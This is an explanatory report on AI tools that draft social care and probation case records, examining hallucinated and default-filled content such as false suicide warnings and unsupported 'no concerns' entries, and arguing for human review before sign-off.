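# Invented and default-filled content in AI-drafted case records, and the case for human review before sign-off

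## How AI tools turn a conversation into a case record

A case record is the file an organisation keeps about a person it helps. It includes notes of visits and phone calls, assessments, plans, letters and reports to other bodies. Social workers, child protection staff, probation officers, counsellors and disability support workers all write case records. Their field is commonly called human services, which means help of this kind from public bodies, charities and licensed professionals.

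Many people besides the author read a case record. When a worker leaves, the next one picks up the case from the file. Managers use it to supervise staff and to decide who gets a service. Courts depend on it too. In England and Wales, a probation officer's interview notes feed the pre-sentence report, which the court reads before choosing a sentence. Funders want proof of what they paid for, and in the United States companies such as Therap Services (2026) sell care agencies software that handles both documentation and billing. The person described may also read the record. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, discussed this in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. He said that adults come back and ask to see the files social workers kept on them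 as children, and that they find a record of their life there.

Until recently, workers wrote case records from memory and brief notes. An AI documentation tool, or AI scribe, uses generative AI to draft the note, assessment, letter or report from a recording, dictation or earlier records. Workers then check the draft instead of writing the document themselves.

### From the recording to the official file

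Suppose a social worker visits an 82-year-old man to assess what care he needs. She asks if she may record the conversation, puts her phone on the table and opens an AI tool. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) describes one such tool, Magic Notes, as a web application for in-person and online conversations that runs on any phone, laptop or tablet with a microphone.

Speech recognition software converts audio into text by predicting each character from the audio's features and the characters before it. According to the University of Melbourne's *About Automatic Speech Recognition*, the software produces several possible transcripts and ranks them by probability, so the text on the screen is a best guess.

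The transcript then goes to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model also receives an instruction to write a case note. It generates the note piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the transcript, the instruction and the note so far.

The model usually writes into a template, a fixed set of headings or fields that the draft must follow. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe tools that record, transcribe and summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. *Transcribing trust*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies AI's effects on society, mentions documents formatted in advance to fit existing public-sector systems. For the man of 82, the headings might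 be mobility, meals, medication and memory. His conversation moved back and forth among these topics and also covered the cat and the weather, and the model sorts, shortens and rewords it. This goes well beyond transcription. In an article also called *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025), one of the institute's directors, suggests that "transcription tool" is becoming a misnomer, since many products also summarise, write reports or support decisions.

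The tool returns a draft, which is the text before anyone has accepted it. The worker has to check the draft against the conversation, her own observations, and any earlier records she gave the tool. A microphone picks up only sound, so she has to add what she saw, such as an empty fridge or the man glancing at his daughter before each answer. Parker asks whether note-taking will come to cover only what people say aloud and leave out body language, silences and movement.

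A named worker corrects the draft, which may contain errors, some of them serious, and then signs it off, accepting it as the official record. CASCAIDr (2026), an English advice organisation on social care law, summarised the Ada Lovelace Institute's interview study of 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. It reported that suppliers design the tools so that nothing moves forward before sign-off. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff then copy the edited text into Mosaic, the council's case management system. A later reader may not know that software wrote the first version, and the institute has asked for some kind of watermark on such records. However, social workers told its researchers that they could often recognise the software's prose, which is more formal and clinical than their own.

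Not all the social workers in the institute's study used every step of the process. Some let the tool record and summarise the conversation. Others only recorded it, and wrote the report themselves from the transcript. A third group made no recordings and dictated or typed their notes into the tool afterwards, sometimes while travelling between appointments. This avoids the question of consent to recording, but the draft then relies on the worker's memory, and there is no recording to check it against.

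### Purpose-built tools and general chatbots

Magic Notes is one of several products made for this work. Beam, a British social enterprise, launched it in 2023, at first for its own caseworkers, who were struggling with their paperwork. The UK government has built two more, Minute and Justice Transcribe. Minute comes from i.AI, an AI team inside government, which has tried it in social care with the Local Government Association. The Ministry of Justice and HM Prison and Probation Service built Justice Transcribe, which probation officers use for their meetings with people under supervision. Some older suppliers of social care software are adding their own tools.

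General-purpose assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude can do much of the same job, since the purpose-built tools run on similar models. Some employers have approved and licensed one. The problem arises when a worker pastes notes about a family into a public chatbot on her own initiative. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned research on AI use in 2025. Its summary, *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, reports that 24% of 155 social workers surveyed said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. This doesn't mean their employers had forbidden it, but people in the accompanying focus groups described colleagues sharing personal information with publicly available chatbots.

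Dedicated tools differ from public chatbots largely in the limits on their data use and in how they are evaluated. Newcastle City Council's public record of its Magic Notes contract limits Beam's access to personal data to processing, transcribing and summarising recordings to generate case notes. The Social Work England research found that it is often unclear how a public chatbot processes or stores what a user types. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) says that some dedicated suppliers commit to a joint pilot and evaluation with every council that takes their tool, and that "shadow use" of generic tools is less likely to get such scrutiny.

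### How many people use them

Far more figures are available for Britain than for any other country. Parker's 2026 article reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. In April 2026 Beam claimed to work with over 100. Social Enterprise UK's *Member updates* reports that Magic Notes has 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations, including health, central government and employment services as well as councils. The larger numbers appear to be the supplier's own, and it is unclear what counts as a user. The definition makes a large difference in Dumfries and Galloway, where the council trained 1,100 staff but has about 300 regular users.

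Surveys of the workforce are small. In the 2025 survey of 155 social workers, 40% had used AI with direction from their employer. Parker's 2025 article cites an estimate that around a third of social workers used generative tools that can transcribe. The UK government said in its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, that it had "limited information" about the use of AI in practice. In November 2026, the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, non-statutory guidance for England that covers both children's and adults' services.

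Probation use is easier to count because one ministry runs one tool. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) recorded over 150,000 summarised meetings between October 2025 and 12 February 2026. The ministry rolled the tool out to all probation officers in February and March, and the August edition of the same publication put the total at over 1.2 million by 29 July. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports over 1.5 million by 14 September, and over 12,000 officers with the tool. The ministry is also piloting a version in the courts that drafts interview notes as one input to pre-sentence reports.

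There seem to be no comparable public counts for human services in the United States and Australia, but American suppliers are selling the technology. In April 2026, Therap Services added a module that summarises existing case notes, with a disclaimer on each summary that the content is AI-generated and needs review. In Singapore, Berita Harian's *Pekerja sosial PPIS jimat masa guna AI catat nota sesi kaunseling* reports that PPIS, which runs family service centres, began drafting case notes in April 2025 with Scribe, a tool from the public-sector developer Open Government Products. PPIS extended it to all its sites two months later.

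A council that has bought a tool may still bar it from the most consequential work. Some authorities in the Ada Lovelace study ban AI transcription from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about mental capacity. Others encourage it for this work, provided the person consents and the worker reviews the output. Some police forces prohibit AI transcription in joint meetings, so a social worker may use the tool at one child protection conference and take notes by hand at the next.

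### Why staff want them

The main reason for using these tools is paperwork. According to Parker's 2026 article, social workers spend only around 20% of the working week face to face with the people they serve. A time-use study by Dumfries and Galloway Council found that its children and families staff worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for and spent about a third of their time on administration. The council could not afford more administrative staff. The government's announcement *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* says that probation officers had been copying handwritten notes into digital systems between meetings.

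Taking notes also makes it harder to listen. In Kingston, a London borough, social workers traditionally took minimal notes on visits to keep the conversation personal, and the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study notes that this can make the report slower to write afterwards. With a recording, the worker can attend to the person and still have the detail. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they felt more present in meetings, and some of Morgan's staff told him that manual recording had taken up 30 to 40% of the time in complex meetings. The tools have also made the job more accessible for some neurodivergent or disabled workers.

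Part of the recording burden would remain whatever software social workers used. The National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, written for the Department for Education, identifies over-recording as a reason social workers spend longer on records than they need to. A tool that makes long notes easy to produce does not reduce over-recording and could make it worse.

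### How much time they save

Morgan's figure for the Dumfries and Galloway pilot is "up to nine hours a week on average". The phrase is hard to interpret because "up to" suggests a maximum and "on average" a mean. He attributed the figure to staff reports and to data he did not describe. The pilot ran in one adult protection team with significant vacancies. The council plans to repeat its time study after twelve months of full use, which would be better evidence.

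Ministers quote a 63% cut in administrative time from a pilot of Magic Notes at Swindon Borough Council. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the average time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the average assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The shorter conversations deserve some suspicion, because these tools are usually justified as freeing time for people, and here the time with the person fell by two thirds. Perhaps the worker no longer had to stop and write, but the figures alone don't show whether that was the reason.

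For probation, the Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time in its pilot and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5, but doesn't explain how it measured either. It quotes an officer who, for the first time, finished all the notes for a day of ten appointments before going home, at 8pm. The ministry and the prison and probation service expect Justice Transcribe to save around 450,000 hours a year, an estimate that the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* repeats and attributes to them. Across 12,000 officers, that is 37.5 hours each per year, or less than an hour a week. This is far less than nine hours, though a supervision meeting also needs a much shorter write-up than a full assessment.

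The ministry describes its running total of about 200,000 hours saved as illustrative only. It assumes that each of 1.2 million meetings saved ten minutes. The calculation does not account for the length or type of meeting, how officers use the tool, or the quality of the summary.

The Ada Lovelace study's 39 interviews are too few to yield an average, but they show how widely time savings varied. Some social workers said they had halved the time they spent producing documents and saved several hours a week. A few said they could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Others reported saving two or three minutes here and there. All of these savings are self-reported, as are the benefits to wellbeing and note quality that probation staff described to their employers.

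Morgan said that his council would not use the saved hours to raise caseloads, but that some other areas had seen an opportunity to do so. Most of the social workers in the study felt that the time was still theirs to use, though one team leader expected that targets might change this. Some saved no time because they checked each draft line by line against their memory of the conversation, which took as long as the writing used to.

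## Invented content: statements the source does not support

A social worker who checks a draft line by line compares it with its source, meaning the conversation, her own observations and any earlier records she gave the tool. Suppose the draft about the 82-year-old man says that he has fallen twice this year, but nobody mentioned falls during the visit, the worker saw no sign of one, and the earlier records contain nothing about them. The statement is therefore unsupported. It is also invented content, commonly called hallucination, because the model generated it as a specific detail.

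Even if the man did fall twice, the statement is invented, because the model had no information about falls. If a manager later asks where the number came from, the worker will have no answer. Defining invention by the source also suits how workers check records, because they can replay a recording but often can't find out whether everything in a note is true.

A statement can also be false and still have support. If the man says he cooks every day but his fridge is empty, "he told me he cooks every day" accurately records the conversation. "He cooks every day" is worse because it presents his claim as fact.

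Some unsupported statements occur because the template has an empty field to fill. For example, a draft may have "no concerns" under the alcohol heading although nobody mentioned alcohol. These statements are usually stock answers with no specific detail.

### Errors that look like invention

A mishearing starts from real speech and is most likely where words sound alike. For example, "She comes on Sundays" might become "she comes some days". *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) separates such errors from hallucinations, which it defines as fluent and coherent output entirely disconnected from the input. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found tools confusing drugs with similar names.

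A draft can also attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Imagine that the man's daughter says she has been drinking to get to sleep, and the draft records that he has. Every word came from the conversation, but the record now wrongly suggests that an old man has a drinking problem. There are many more chances for this error at a child protection conference with a dozen people in the room than on a home visit.

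In some of the Healthwatch cases, the tool omitted critical instructions for repeat prescriptions. Reviewers cannot find omissions by reading the draft alone, because the draft looks complete.

Softened wording keeps the subject but changes what a reader understands. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in Victoria, Australia, in which ChatGPT called a doll used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy" in a child protection worker's document.

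A draft can also reverse the meaning of its source. One MRI summary contained the phrase "null demyelination", meaning that the patient did not have a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but an AI tool recorded that the patient did. Dropping the "not" from "he's not taking his tablets" would cause the same kind of error. A reversed statement is also unsupported, but the source still contains the right answer.

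Some inspectors use fewer categories. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario's Auditor General found incorrect information, hallucinations and incomplete information in the output of medical scribes approved for use in the province. For a worker with a recording, it helps to split "incorrect" further. She can find a mishearing or a mix-up of speakers by replaying the relevant part of the recording, but an invention matches no part of it, so she may have to listen to the whole conversation to be sure that nobody said it.

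### Invention during speech recognition

Invention can happen when the software turns audio into text, before any summarising begins. Most of the research concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. One part of Whisper encodes the audio, and another part, the decoder, writes the transcript and works much like a language model. While someone speaks clearly, the audio largely determines what the decoder writes next. During a long silence, or while a kettle boils, the audio provides little information and the decoder relies on patterns learned in training. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that the decoder then writes fluent text because it was trained to. It has no symbol for silence, so it can avoid writing text only by stopping, which it does poorly.

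Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *Careless Whisper*. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. They cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and transcribed them with Whisper in April and May 2023.

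Invented text tends to change between runs more than transcribed speech does, so the researchers picked out segments where the two runs differed by several words and Whisper had produced more text than the human transcriber. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added a mixing bowl and softened butter, and its May transcript added an egg wash. Both also had "take" for "pick", an ordinary transcription error. The researchers reviewed the candidates by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

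They judged 38% of these inventions harmful. Some added violence or sex, others added false names, relationships or health conditions, and others were broadcaster-style phrases or thanks to viewers for watching. One invention added a sentence to a speaker's retelling of a story about a father who climbs a tree to fetch a cat, saying that other people sat next to a girl and "fondled her". Another added a remark about somebody's handicap to a man's account of his wife making him a doctor's appointment. Either sentence could cause harm in a child protection file.

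The 187 inventions amount to nearly five per hour of audio, but that figure should not be applied to today's products. The model is three years old, more than half the audio came from people with aphasia, and the researchers fed it in as isolated sentences. On the other hand, their method would miss an invention that came out the same both times. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained a larger share of silence, which is the finding most relevant to human services. Aphasia causes long pauses, and distress or answering in a second language can too.

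Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified Whisper that produced no harmful inventions on the same AphasiaBank recordings. The model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, however, and its developers dealt with this by deleting any word that supposedly lasted less than a twentieth of a second.

To find which sounds make Whisper invent text, Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that it had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both, which made 416,000 test files (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025). They chose this arrangement because they had found that it induced many inventions. They also tested audio with no speech in it. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of these inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper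 via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which summarises their results. Much of that text consisted of fillers, repeated acknowledgements and phrases typical of subtitles.

Zolkepli reports higher rates for the same model, which wrote words on 61.9% of 42 clips of an empty room and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. If a lone full stop counts as output, the model wrote something on every clip. Zolkepli points out that published rates for one model on the same audio can differ more than tenfold depending on what the researcher counts.

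A visit to an old man's kitchen is mostly speech. Zolkepli also searched ordinary recordings for two signs of failure: words where a separate program detected no voice, and the same word or fragment repeated six or more times in a row. These appeared in 2.94% of clips from spontaneous meetings recorded with a distant microphone, and in 0.01% of clips of prepared reading aloud. A recording made by a phone on a kitchen table is much more like the meetings than the reading.

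Training the recogniser to write nothing for noise and silence can reduce inventions, but it can also make the recogniser miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly in this way wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for standard Whisper. Zolkepli then trained new versions on audio without speech together with computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best of these wrote words on one of 42 silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for nearly half of a larger set of real recordings without voices. These results come from a company preprint, and other researchers have yet to repeat them.

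None of these studies tested a product sold to social workers. Many products use a voice detector to keep the silent parts from reaching the recogniser, and Zolkepli agrees that this helps. A council could start testing its own tool by leaving it running in an empty room.

### Invention during summarising

The language model that turns the transcript into a case note can add its own inventions even when the transcript is perfect, because it tends to write what usually comes next in similar notes.

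*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript of a consultation about stomach pain and the note a language model wrote from it. The patient says that he smoked for about fifteen years and quit ten years ago. The note records a "15 pack-year history", following the convention doctors normally use for smoking. A pack-year means one packet a day for a year, so the figure is correct only if he smoked a packet a day, and nobody asked him how much he smoked. Medical notes also generally open with the patient's age, and this one calls him a 54-year-old, though the transcript doesn't give his age.

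The same thing could easily happen in social care. A widower might say that he lives alone, sleeps badly and has stopped going out. Many real notes about such a man would also mention low mood, and some would mention thoughts of suicide. A model trained on such notes may add these to his record even if he mentioned neither.

Statements invented by speech recognition can also pass into the summary. A stray "thank you for watching" in a transcript is obviously wrong, but an invented sentence about an uncle may not be. Once the model has rewritten that sentence in the style of a case note, it looks like the rest of the note. A worker who checks the note against the transcript will find the uncle there and conclude that the statement has support, because the error can only be found by checking the recording.

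### What social workers found in their drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews are the main published evidence of invented content in social care. The institute conducted the interviews from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr, and published the study in February 2026. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools. The rest were with senior managers who bought or evaluated the tools and with technical experts from companies and universities.

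In the most serious case, a social worker found that her draft attributed suicidal thoughts to a client. She said in an interview, quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, that the client had "at no point" talked about them. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the subject never came up in the conversation. If that is right, the tool invented the statement, rather than mistranscribing an answer or mistaking the worker's question for the client's reply. The published accounts don't show whether the error arose in the transcript or in the summary.

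In the case Bruff described, the worker deleted the false suicide warning before the note reached the council's system. Some retellings omit this detail. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian campaigning charity CARE, refers to false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. If the warning had reached the record, the next worker would probably have treated it as part of the person's history, because few people reading a file would think to ask whether a suicide warning was real.

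Interviewees also described misspelt names, the names of the wrong people, and what one of them called "gibberish", which Parker says appeared around names. A misspelling is probably a mishearing, since speech recognition has trouble with unusual names. A different person's name might be a mishearing, a mix-up or an invention, and the accounts are too short to tell which. At least some of these errors reached the record. One social worker said that a colleague had not proofread a document properly, and that a child's file now contained either wrong names or somebody talking about their cat.

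The tool included the cat because somebody had talked about it, so the cat was not invented. Bruff gave a similar example, in which a document covered the weather or someone's pets when the worker needed it to describe the intense arguments between a child's parents and how much they distressed the child. He didn't say whether the draft left the arguments out or only made them hard to notice. Either way, such a draft could misrepresent the child's life even if the source supported every sentence.

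These examples show that invention happens in real social work, but not how often, because the researchers collected people's recollections and did not compare drafts with recordings. People are more likely to remember a false suicide warning than a wrong date. Some accounts also concern colleagues' records, which the speaker may have had a reason to judge harshly. But even the people who had gained most from the tools, and wanted more AI in social care, reported such errors.

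### Anxiety, diagnoses and old files

Some statements are hard to classify even with the whole source available. For example, a draft made from a recording might say that the man "appeared anxious", but the transcript contains only his words. If he said "I'm worried sick about the bills", the draft can say that he is worried about the bills. If he said nothing like that, the phrase is invented, even if the worker remembers him wringing his hands. She can support the statement by adding what she saw. "He wrung his hands when we discussed money" would be better than "appeared anxious" because another reader can judge it.

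Software that analyses tone of voice might one day offer a firmer basis, but current tools seem weak at this. In HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, said his employer's scribe is not good at picking up emotional tone, though this is one therapist's opinion of one product. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say.

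A draft can also present a detail from an earlier file as if it were current. Suppose the worker gave the tool last year's assessment, which says that the man uses a walking frame. That supports the detail only for last year. If the note of today's visit says "He uses a walking frame", the reader will assume he still does, when he may have moved on to a wheelchair or recovered. The draft should give the date and the document the detail came from. Without them, the worker cannot easily tell an old fact from a new invention without searching the file. The age in the stomach patient's note could have come from an earlier record, since the doctor in the transcript refers to a chart.

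Inferences are even harder to classify. Suppose a doctor hears about burning pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen, and orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria, but never says the patient has an ulcer. If the draft says "peptic ulcer disease", that diagnosis counts as invented under a strict rule that accepts only what somebody said. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for Augnito, a medical speech software company, think the strict rule is wrong for medicine because interpreting what patients say is part of writing a clinical note.

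They tested their view on notes that a language model had written from 100 anonymised consultations. The notes used the standard medical format SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). A second language model compared each claim in a note with the transcript. When it was instructed to mark anything the transcript did not directly state, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions. The judge was now to accept a claim if someone had stated it, if it was a paraphrase or a medical term for something stated, or if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the symptoms. It was also to accept standard summary phrases that fitted the overall picture, and plans that fitted the treatment. It still had to reject some things:

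- a specific medicine, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the conversation
- a test or procedure that nobody mentioned
- a diagnosis that nobody stated and the symptoms did not suggest
- anything that contradicted what someone said

The researchers also gave the judge medical reference material and told it to look for support in all four parts of the note. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% human annotators found. The researchers conclude that most of what the strict rule flags is valid clinical reasoning.

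The result is weaker than it looks because the new instructions relaxed two rules at once, allowing the judge to accept both paraphrases and unspoken diagnoses. Few would defend the strict judge's rejection of "nausea without emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", since emesis is the medical word for vomiting. Accepting a paraphrase adds no information to the record, but accepting an unspoken diagnosis does. The study reports only the overall fall in the rate, so it does not show how much each change contributed. The judge and the human annotators may also have objected to different claims, even though their averages were similar.

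Some of the accepted claims are also doubtful by the study's own standards. The judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs. It also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if his symptoms persisted, on the grounds that guidelines recommend this. But the doctor had not mentioned a referral, and a plan is supposed to record what the doctor decided, even if a referral would be sensible.

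### What each rule would let into a social work record

Under a strict rule that allows paraphrase, a draft could include "has difficulty with stairs" if a man said "I can't get up the stairs any more", but not "at risk of falls" unless the worker added that judgement herself. The rule would also let in a good deal of poor material, including irrelevant remarks about the cat or the weather. It would allow a neighbour's claim that a mother drinks, so the draft has to name who said it. The worker would have to write the analysis herself, which takes time, but analysing a family's situation is the part of the job that most needs her training.

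The looser rule would save her that time, but it would also let in the model's opinions. Suppose the old man's daughter answers questions for him and keeps his bank card. One experienced social worker might infer financial abuse, while another might think she is helping with the shopping. The phrase "possible financial abuse" in a draft would pass as a reasonable inference and look like the worker's own conclusion on file. The doctor who suspects an ulcer can order a breath test, but no such test shows whether a daughter is controlling her father, and an early suspicion may stay on the file for years.

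The draft attributed suicidal thoughts to a client who had not expressed any. If the client had sounded isolated and hopeless, a lenient judge might have passed even this statement, arguing that a trained professional would infer a risk of suicide. A worker who is concerned about suicide should ask about it and record the answer, or record the concern as her own and give her reasons.

The strict rule, with paraphrase allowed, is therefore safer for case records. The risk of the looser rule is clearest in plans. A draft could say that the worker will refer a mother to a parenting course, because that is normal practice, even though nobody offered her one, and six months later a court could read the file and ask why she never went.

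## Default-filled content: the usual answer where nothing was said

Default-filled content is an unsupported statement that fills a field with the usual or expected answer when the source doesn't give one, like the "no concerns" about alcohol mentioned earlier. It is usually true, and unlike an invented fall, it gives a reader no reason to question it.

Default-filled content can mislead even when it is true. A reader who finds "no concerns" about alcohol in a man's file will assume that somebody considered the question. If nobody did, she now believes something false about the visit, even if the man does not drink.

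### Where the usual answer comes from

Some defaults come from software with no AI in it. Long before generative AI, electronic health records let doctors insert a complete normal physical examination with a click and then edit whatever was abnormal. A doctor who only listened to the patient's chest and forgot to edit the rest signed a statement that the abdomen was normal too. The same systems let doctors copy their last note into today's. Health record auditors call a note cloned when it is nearly identical to an earlier one.

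If a worker writes "home clean, children well presented" in January and copies it into each monthly note until June, the file appears to contain six observations of the home when it contains only one. AI tools that receive earlier records can repeat an old observation in a way that is harder to spot, because the model may reword it each time. A manager who compares the notes will then find no matching text.

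Other defaults arise because a template, or the instruction given to the model with it, requires text under every heading. People have long written "none" in a box just to finish a form, and with generative AI, the model fills the box instead. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes a pilot of DAX Copilot, a medical scribe that returned a full templated note or part of one, with sections such as the history, the physical examination and the plan. Doctors do much of a physical examination in silence, and unless they say their findings aloud, the recording contains very little for the model to put under that heading.

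The only new source of default-filled content is the language model's tendency to supply the typical answer, which it may do even where the template allows a blank. In real case notes, the "Alcohol" field probably contains "no concerns" far more often than a note that nobody asked. The phrase "alert, in no acute distress" in the stomach patient's note is a good example of this tendency.

Experts can overlook unsupported stock phrases. In *The hidden risks of AI-generated progress notes in psychotherapy*, the psychiatrist Lazarus (2026) imagines a session in which a man describes sitting in his car for nearly 20 minutes after visiting his mother in a nursing home. The therapist makes no targeted intervention. Lazarus then imagines the note an AI tool might write, which includes "Coping strategies reviewed". He calls the note technically correct but empty, although nothing in his account of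 the session suggests that anyone reviewed coping strategies.

The origin of default-filled content is often hard to identify from a finished note. ClearHealthCosts, an American news site, obtained a transcript of a forum where therapists on the Alma platform discussed its drafting tool, Note Assist. One therapist found that the tool had added a line under every goal in a client's treatment plan saying the session had not addressed that goal. Another reported that notes sometimes recorded that "no interventions were reviewed". The repeated wording under the goals suggests a template, though the post is too short to be sure. Alma and its supplier, Upheal, told the site that a fault in December 2024 had put inaccuracies into one section of about 1% of all the notes the tool had produced, and that they had fixed it within two working days. They did not say whether the lines about goals were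 part of that fault.

An organisation can investigate default answers by running several unrelated conversations through its tool. If the same text comes back word for word every time, the software is probably inserting it, and the supplier can remove it. If the wording varies but the answer is always "no concerns", the model is probably writing it. The organisation can then drop the requirement to fill every heading and see whether the answers stop.

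### A fictional home visit

A fictional example can show what defaults look like in a social care record. A social worker visits the 82-year-old man from the earlier examples, here called Mr Ellis. She asks at the door whether she may record the visit, and he and his daughter both agree. The daughter stays in the room throughout.

The worker asks how he is getting about. "I can't do the stairs now," he says, "so I sleep down here." He tells her his daughter brings a cooked dinner on Sundays and he has toast the rest of the week. When the worker asks whether he takes his tablets, he says, "Most days. The white ones make me dizzy." His daughter says he forgets things and rang her twice on Tuesday with the same question. He says he was worried about the cat. The worker offers to ask an occupational therapist about a second stair rail, and he says that would be all right. The recording ends there.

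The council's template has eight fields, and the tool fills all of them.

| Field | Draft | Discussed in the visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Mr Ellis cannot manage the stairs and sleeps downstairs. | Yes |
| Meals | His daughter brings a cooked meal on Sundays. He eats toast on other days. | Yes |
| Medication | He takes his tablets daily. One type makes him dizzy. | Yes |
| Memory | Mr Ellis is forgetful and repeats questions. | Yes |
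| Alcohol | No concerns. | No |
| Safeguarding | No safeguarding concerns identified. | No |
| Consent to share information | Mr Ellis consents to the sharing of his information with relevant agencies. | No |
| Next steps | Refer to occupational therapy for a second stair rail. | Yes |

Someone doing a full audit would also question the wording under medication and memory, but those entries are at least based on something somebody said. The alcohol, safeguarding and consent entries have no basis in the visit. They look the same as the other entries, and the consent entry is the most official-sounding sentence in the draft.

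It may also be the first to have an effect, because the worker is about to send Mr Ellis's details to an occupational therapist. Anyone who checks whether he agreed to that will find a "yes" in the record.

### Why reviewers learn to skip them

A worker who reads this draft the same afternoon will probably compare it with her memory. She remembers the stairs and the toast, but she has no memory of discussing alcohol to compare with "no concerns", and the phrase doesn't prompt her to search for one. She has also seen it in most of the drafts she has read this month, and it was nearly always fine.

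A hypothetical example shows how a reviewer can get into the habit of accepting default entries without checking them. Suppose alcohol never came up in 100 visits, all 100 drafts have "no concerns" in the alcohol field, and five of the 100 people have a drinking problem. The recordings can't show which five, so the reviewer would have to contact every person to find out whether each entry is true. At five minutes a call, finding the five errors would take more than eight hours.

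For most of that time she finds nothing. If the five wrong entries are scattered at random, there is a 58% chance that her first ten calls turn up no error, and on average she finds the first one at about the seventeenth call. Most people would have stopped by then. A colleague who never checks the field would still be right 95 times out of 100, and when both have a backlog, it is hard to argue against skipping the check.

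But the alcohol question is on the form to identify those five people, so a 5% error rate in this field means the records miss all of them.

The 95 may be too high as well, because whether a subject comes up is not random. Mr Ellis's daughter was in the room for the whole visit, so the worker could hardly ask him whether anyone at home was mistreating him. If he were afraid of her, he would be unlikely to raise the subject himself. A default based on the usual answer across all clients will therefore be wrong more often for people who had a reason to keep quiet or whom the worker never saw alone.

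The reviewer can avoid most of this by checking only whether the source supports the entry, which means searching the transcript for any mention of drinking. In the 100 visits above, she will find none, so she can remove the entry without knowing anything about the person's drinking.

### Negative findings

A negative finding is a statement that somebody looked for a problem and did not find it. "No safeguarding concerns" and "denied suicidal thoughts" are common ones. ("Denied" is a convention from medical notes, and means that the person was asked and said no.)

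"Denied suicidal thoughts" means both that the person has no suicidal thoughts, or at least admits to none, and that somebody asked. A guess at the first claim will usually be right, but the second is always false when the conversation never touched on suicide. With the illustrative numbers above, "denied suicidal thoughts" would be false for all 100 people, even though 95 of them might have no suicidal thoughts.

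"No safeguarding concerns identified" is literally true even if the worker never considered abuse during the visit, but readers will assume that she looked for it.

A false reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm. The social worker whose draft attributed suicidal thoughts to her client noticed the error because it surprised her. If she had missed it, the next worker would probably have asked the client about suicide. That would have been unfair and upsetting to the client, but someone could then have corrected the file. A false statement that the client denied suicidal thoughts surprises nobody, and it gives the next worker a reason not to ask. If the client later dies, investigators will also find a record of a conversation that never took place.

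The published complaints are mostly about inventions. Therapists on Alma's forum objected to notes that mentioned child sexual abuse, substance abuse and suicidal issues their clients had never had. Nobody quoted from the forum complained of a false denial. That could be because defaults usually pass unnoticed or because the tools rarely produce them. To find out which, somebody would have to compare drafts with recordings and count the fields that were filled in although nothing was said about them.

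### Consent and other statements about procedure

Case records also document what the worker did, such as explaining the complaints process, offering an interpreter, or obtaining consent. An agency may need these statements to show that it followed the law, so they tend to have standard wording, which is easy to insert automatically.

A tool that works from audio is poorly suited to writing consent statements. In the DAX Copilot pilot, clinicians confirmed consent with everyone present before they started recording, so the audio would contain neither the request nor the answer, even though the clinician did everything right. If the draft then states that the patient consented, only the clinician knows whether that is true.

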